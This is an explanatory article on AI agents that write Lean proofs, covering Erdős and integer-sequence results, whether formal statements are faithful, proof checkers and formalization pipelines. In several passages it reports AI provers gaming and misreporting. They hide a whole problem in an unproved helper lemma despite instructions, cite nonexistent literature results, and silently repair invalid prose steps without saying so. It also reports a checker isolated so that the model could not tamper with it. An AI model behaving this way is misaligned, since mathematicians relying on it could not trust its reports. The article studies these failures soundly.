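- **A shared population of partial proofs** lets the provers build on one another's work. A cheaper model ranks seven partial proofs at a time by how plausible, clear and novel they are. The program turns these rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and mostly picks highly rated proofs for further work.

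The agent used AlphaProof in solving Erdős problem 125. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is, roughly, whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers. AlphaProof could not prove the central lemma, that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero at some scales. The prover treated the lemma as too large a step and split it. It first looked for powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, then for gaps between the sums at those scales. AlphaProof proved all the pieces.

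The stronger agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in a public collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some were variants of the main problem, and two were parts of a question from 1970. The computation cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 failures.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on the nine solved problems, and it solved them all. They compared costs on six of the nine. The stronger agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent on two hard problems, and about twice as much on the other four. The comparison may favour the stronger agent, because it includes only problems that agent had solved. The basic agent was not run on the other 344 problems and might have solved some of them. AlphaProof alone and the basic agent with smaller Gemini models both failed on all nine, so the strength of the language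 model seems to have mattered more than the stronger agent's additions.

The benefit to human readers is clearer. In Aletheia's test on Erdős problems, mathematicians had to grade 200 prose solutions to find 13 useful ones. With AlphaProof Nexus, experts had to compare nine formal statements with the original problems but did not have to search the proofs for errors.

The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) later gave the same conjectures to newer models in a simple loop with a text editor, a command line and Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them at an average cost of $10 per resolved conjecture, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Part of that gain came from the newer model. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, adding subagents and a lasting memory to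 the loop made no difference, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers.

These conjectures may have been easy to resolve. DeepMind excluded famous problems, and 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references or links. Adamczewski also accepted the formal statements as they were, and a mistranslated conjecture is probably easier to resolve than the original.

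### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel cannot judge statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the original theorem.

A small ambiguity can matter, as in Problem 125, which originally asked only about "density". The natural density of a set is the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to it. This limit doesn't exist if the share keeps rising and falling without settling. The lower density, roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, always exists. The agent first found a proof for natural density. After the wording was corrected to "lower density", the agent solved that version too. Similarly, the agent settled a question Ben Green had asked about two families of functions, but only for real-valued functions, and Green had meant complex-valued ones.

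For the integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues had the agent first prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's known opening terms. This catches many bad definitions, but it doesn't test whether the conjecture itself is translated correctly. If the translation replaces "infinitely many" with "at least one" in the conjecture, the sequence still has the right terms and the error passes the check.

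Statements from research papers are harder to test this way, and models often mistranslate them. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) checks each translation against a set of simpler statements that are together equivalent to the intended theorem. The translation passes if it implies each of these statements and they jointly imply it. The results agreed with expert judgements 98.8% of the time.

Two systems from autumn 2026 try to improve fidelity. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) trains an open model with a reward that depends on the statement's meaning as well as on whether the proof compiles. A complete proof of the wrong statement earns 0.3, while a complete proof of the right one earns at least 0.9. In *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes the formal statement and compares it with the source before other agents start on the proof.

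| System | Test | Compiled | Faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in the ShadowBench test | 178 advanced problems | 61.8% | 11.2% |
| Turing Agent with GLM-5.3 | 143 statements from computer science papers | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| Turing Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The same 143 statements | 99.3% | 61.5% |
| AIProver alone | Theorems with no public Lean version | – | 36.7% |
| AIProver with Codex | The same collection | – | 62.4% |
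| AIProver with Claude Code | The same collection | – | 79.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. AIProver had to translate the proofs as well as the theorems, and it got credit if any of four attempts was faithful, though a user would still have to work out which one. The gains within each test are large. Without AIProver, Claude Code reached 41.9% and Codex reached 34.1%. With the same two models as Turing Agent, Claude Code reached about 41% and 29%.

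Even with Turing Agent, about four in ten of the statements that compiled did not express the intended theorem. A model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made these judgements, so the verifier's error rates matter here too. The model's task is smaller, however, because it only has to compare a statement and its definitions with a paragraph of prose and can ignore the proof.

Turing Agent also completed Lean proofs for three of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released in October. One of them shows why the exact statement matters even when the proof is valid. The manuscript's main result is about number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Turing Agent verified the counterpart for characteristic zero, where this never happens. OpenAI's own Lean files already contained the central theorem for that case, and the agent mostly connected it to the target statement.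 Chen and colleagues state this openly, but someone who saw only the manuscript's title and a valid certificate could easily think the main result had been verified.

### Missing definitions and hidden assumptions

Before a model can state a research theorem in Lean, it needs formal definitions of everything the theorem mentions. Lean's library, Mathlib, has more than 127,000 definitions, but research papers often use notions that it lacks. The model must then write its own definitions, and mistakes in them can be hard to notice. If a definition includes conditions that no object can satisfy, every statement about all such objects is true, and Lean will accept the proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is well developed.

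A proof can also rely on an unproved assumption, such as the web-sourced axioms in Le Duc and Liberti's experiment. This is easier to prevent than a bad definition, because a program can list the axioms a proof uses. In Adamczewski's test, a checker called SafeVerify accepted a proof only if it used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three and left the original statement and definitions unchanged. The model worked in one isolated environment, and the program compiled and checked its proof in two others, so the model could not tamper with the checker.

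Even such checkers can give different results. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with another tool, Comparator. Comparator rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources. The score fell from 147 to 144.

The instructions for a formalization agent in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) address both problems. For every theorem, the agent must translate the Lean statement back into plain language, print the axioms and report any `sorry`. If it gets stuck, it must leave the gap visible and may not weaken the theorem to make the proof go through. The plain-language version helps a mathematician who doesn't read Lean, although the model could make the same mistake when translating into Lean and back.

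None of these safeguards helps the prover judge an unfinished idea. In a sample of AlphaProof Nexus's failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma. The lemma restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` for a proof. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. In other cases, it marked a lemma as an established result from the literature, but no such result existed. The compiler accepted these files as partial proofs because `sorry` closes any goal. They could not pass the final check, but they could mislead the search, so the stronger agent used another model to rank them.

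Lean can also reject a step whose mathematics is fine. In one of the OpenAI proofs, Turing Agent had the right theorem but could not apply it, because Lean treated two matrix sizes as different until the agent proved them equal. In another, the type checker timed out on long sums, and the agent had to prove a more general inequality separately. A prover that took such errors as evidence against its plan might abandon a correct proof.

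### An informal loop first, Lean afterwards

A prose loop can explore ideas without working out every formal detail, and a Lean agent can then check the one that worked. Le Duc and Liberti planned their final stage this way. Ju and colleagues used this approach on Anderson's question about quasi-complete rings, with Rethlas for the prose proof and a second system, Archon, for the formal one.

Rethlas found the proof in about 45 minutes. Archon took about 80 hours to formalize it, writing roughly 19,000 lines of Lean. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines a day. At that rate, the same code would have taken one person about 80 to 130 working days.

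Archon works in three stages:

1. It divides the prose proof into files and states the theorems and lemmas, with `sorry` for each missing proof.
2. A "Lean agent" fills in the proofs. When it gets stuck, a "plan agent" with a fresh context reviews the strategy and gives it a new task. A single agent had become less willing to keep trying as its record of failures grew.
3. The system confirms that the project compiles and that it contains no `sorry` or added axiom.

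Archon had to fill gaps in the prose proof, formalize key results from six other papers, and work around definitions that Mathlib lacked. People downloaded paywalled papers but gave no mathematical help. They also reviewed a simplified version of the final statement, and Comparator confirmed that Archon had proved exactly that statement.

In a side experiment, Ju and colleagues tested whether mathematical advice would have saved time. With three gaps left, they copied the project and added a written outline for closing the gaps to one copy. Archon finished that copy in 2 hours 12 minutes and the other in 3 hours 43 minutes. It didn't follow the suggested route, but it used some of the intermediate results. Each version was run only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

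The same order of work has succeeded on a proof by Aletheia. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that wrote 8,513 lines of Lean to formalize a paper whose main theorem Aletheia had found. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, had failed to formalize the same paper after tens of hours.

The model verifier still has several jobs in such a pipeline. It first checks the prose proof, which can expose a hopeless plan before 80 hours are spent formalizing it. During formalization, a model can compare new statements with their source. Turing Agent does this only for intermediate claims whose meaning is in doubt, since reviewing all of them would take too many resources. Before Turing Agent's provers start on a set of smaller claims, Lean confirms that those claims together imply the larger one. At the end, another review checks whether the Lean proof follows the original argument.

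That last review matters because a formal proof can use a different argument from the one it was meant to check. Jana and colleagues cite a study in which models translating prose proofs into Lean often repaired invalid steps without reporting them. The resulting Lean proof supports the theorem, but the prose remains wrong, as probably happened with one of Le Duc and Liberti's certificates. Jana and colleagues know of no reliable automatic test for such repairs, and their training reward does not account for them.

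Someone also has to judge whether the result is new and worth having. Lean accepted GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 397, but according to Liu, somebody had already solved it. A literature search could have found the earlier solution, but Lean's kernel has no access to the literature.

### Certainty and readability

The case for formal checking is that no researcher has time to check every result they use, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Provers that write hundreds of lemmas a day make the bottleneck worse. With a formal proof, a reader can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions, because the risk of a false step no longer depends on the number of lemmas.

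Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to formalize the theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Nobody will read that much code to learn why the theorem is true, but in this case mathematicians already have a proof in prose. An expert review cited by Jana and colleagues found the model good at repairing individual proofs but poor at designing definitions, which would make the code harder to reuse.

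Formal code also needs upkeep. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recalls that in Lean's earlier years, a new version could break existing theorems. The problem has not entirely gone away, and DeepMind had to drop eight of its 500 integer-sequence conjectures after an upgrade.

Readers of a new theorem may want to understand why it is true, as well as know that its proof has been checked. For example, one of the nine Erdős results solves a problem that asks for an infinite set of numbers in which no element *a* divides the sum of two larger elements *b* and *c*. The set must also have at least *C*√*N* members up to *N*, for some constant *C* > 0 and every large *N*. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks. The numbers in each block lie between some *P* and 1.1*P*, and no three of them are equally spaced.

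Tsoukalas and colleagues give a prose version of the Lean proof. If *a*, *b* and *c* are in the same block, then *b* + *c* is less than 3*a*, so *a* can divide *b* + *c* only if the sum equals 2*a*. The prose version rules this out because *a* would then lie exactly halfway between *b* and *c*, which the spacing condition forbids. But the condition is unnecessary, because *b* and *c* are both larger than *a*, so their sum is always more than 2*a*. Evenly spaced numbers in each block would have worked just as well. The proof is correct, so Lean accepted it, but a reader of the prose version can quickly find a simpler one.

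For a result that other work will depend on, the best product is therefore a readable proof together with a Lean certificate whose statement and definitions an expert has checked. Producing this takes a long time for most research mathematics; Archon, for example, took 80 hours. When the library covers the subject, it makes sense to use Lean for checking from the start, because the prover can then make as many attempts as the budget allows. Elsewhere, it is more practical to start with a prose loop and formalize an argument once it looks good enough to justify the effort.
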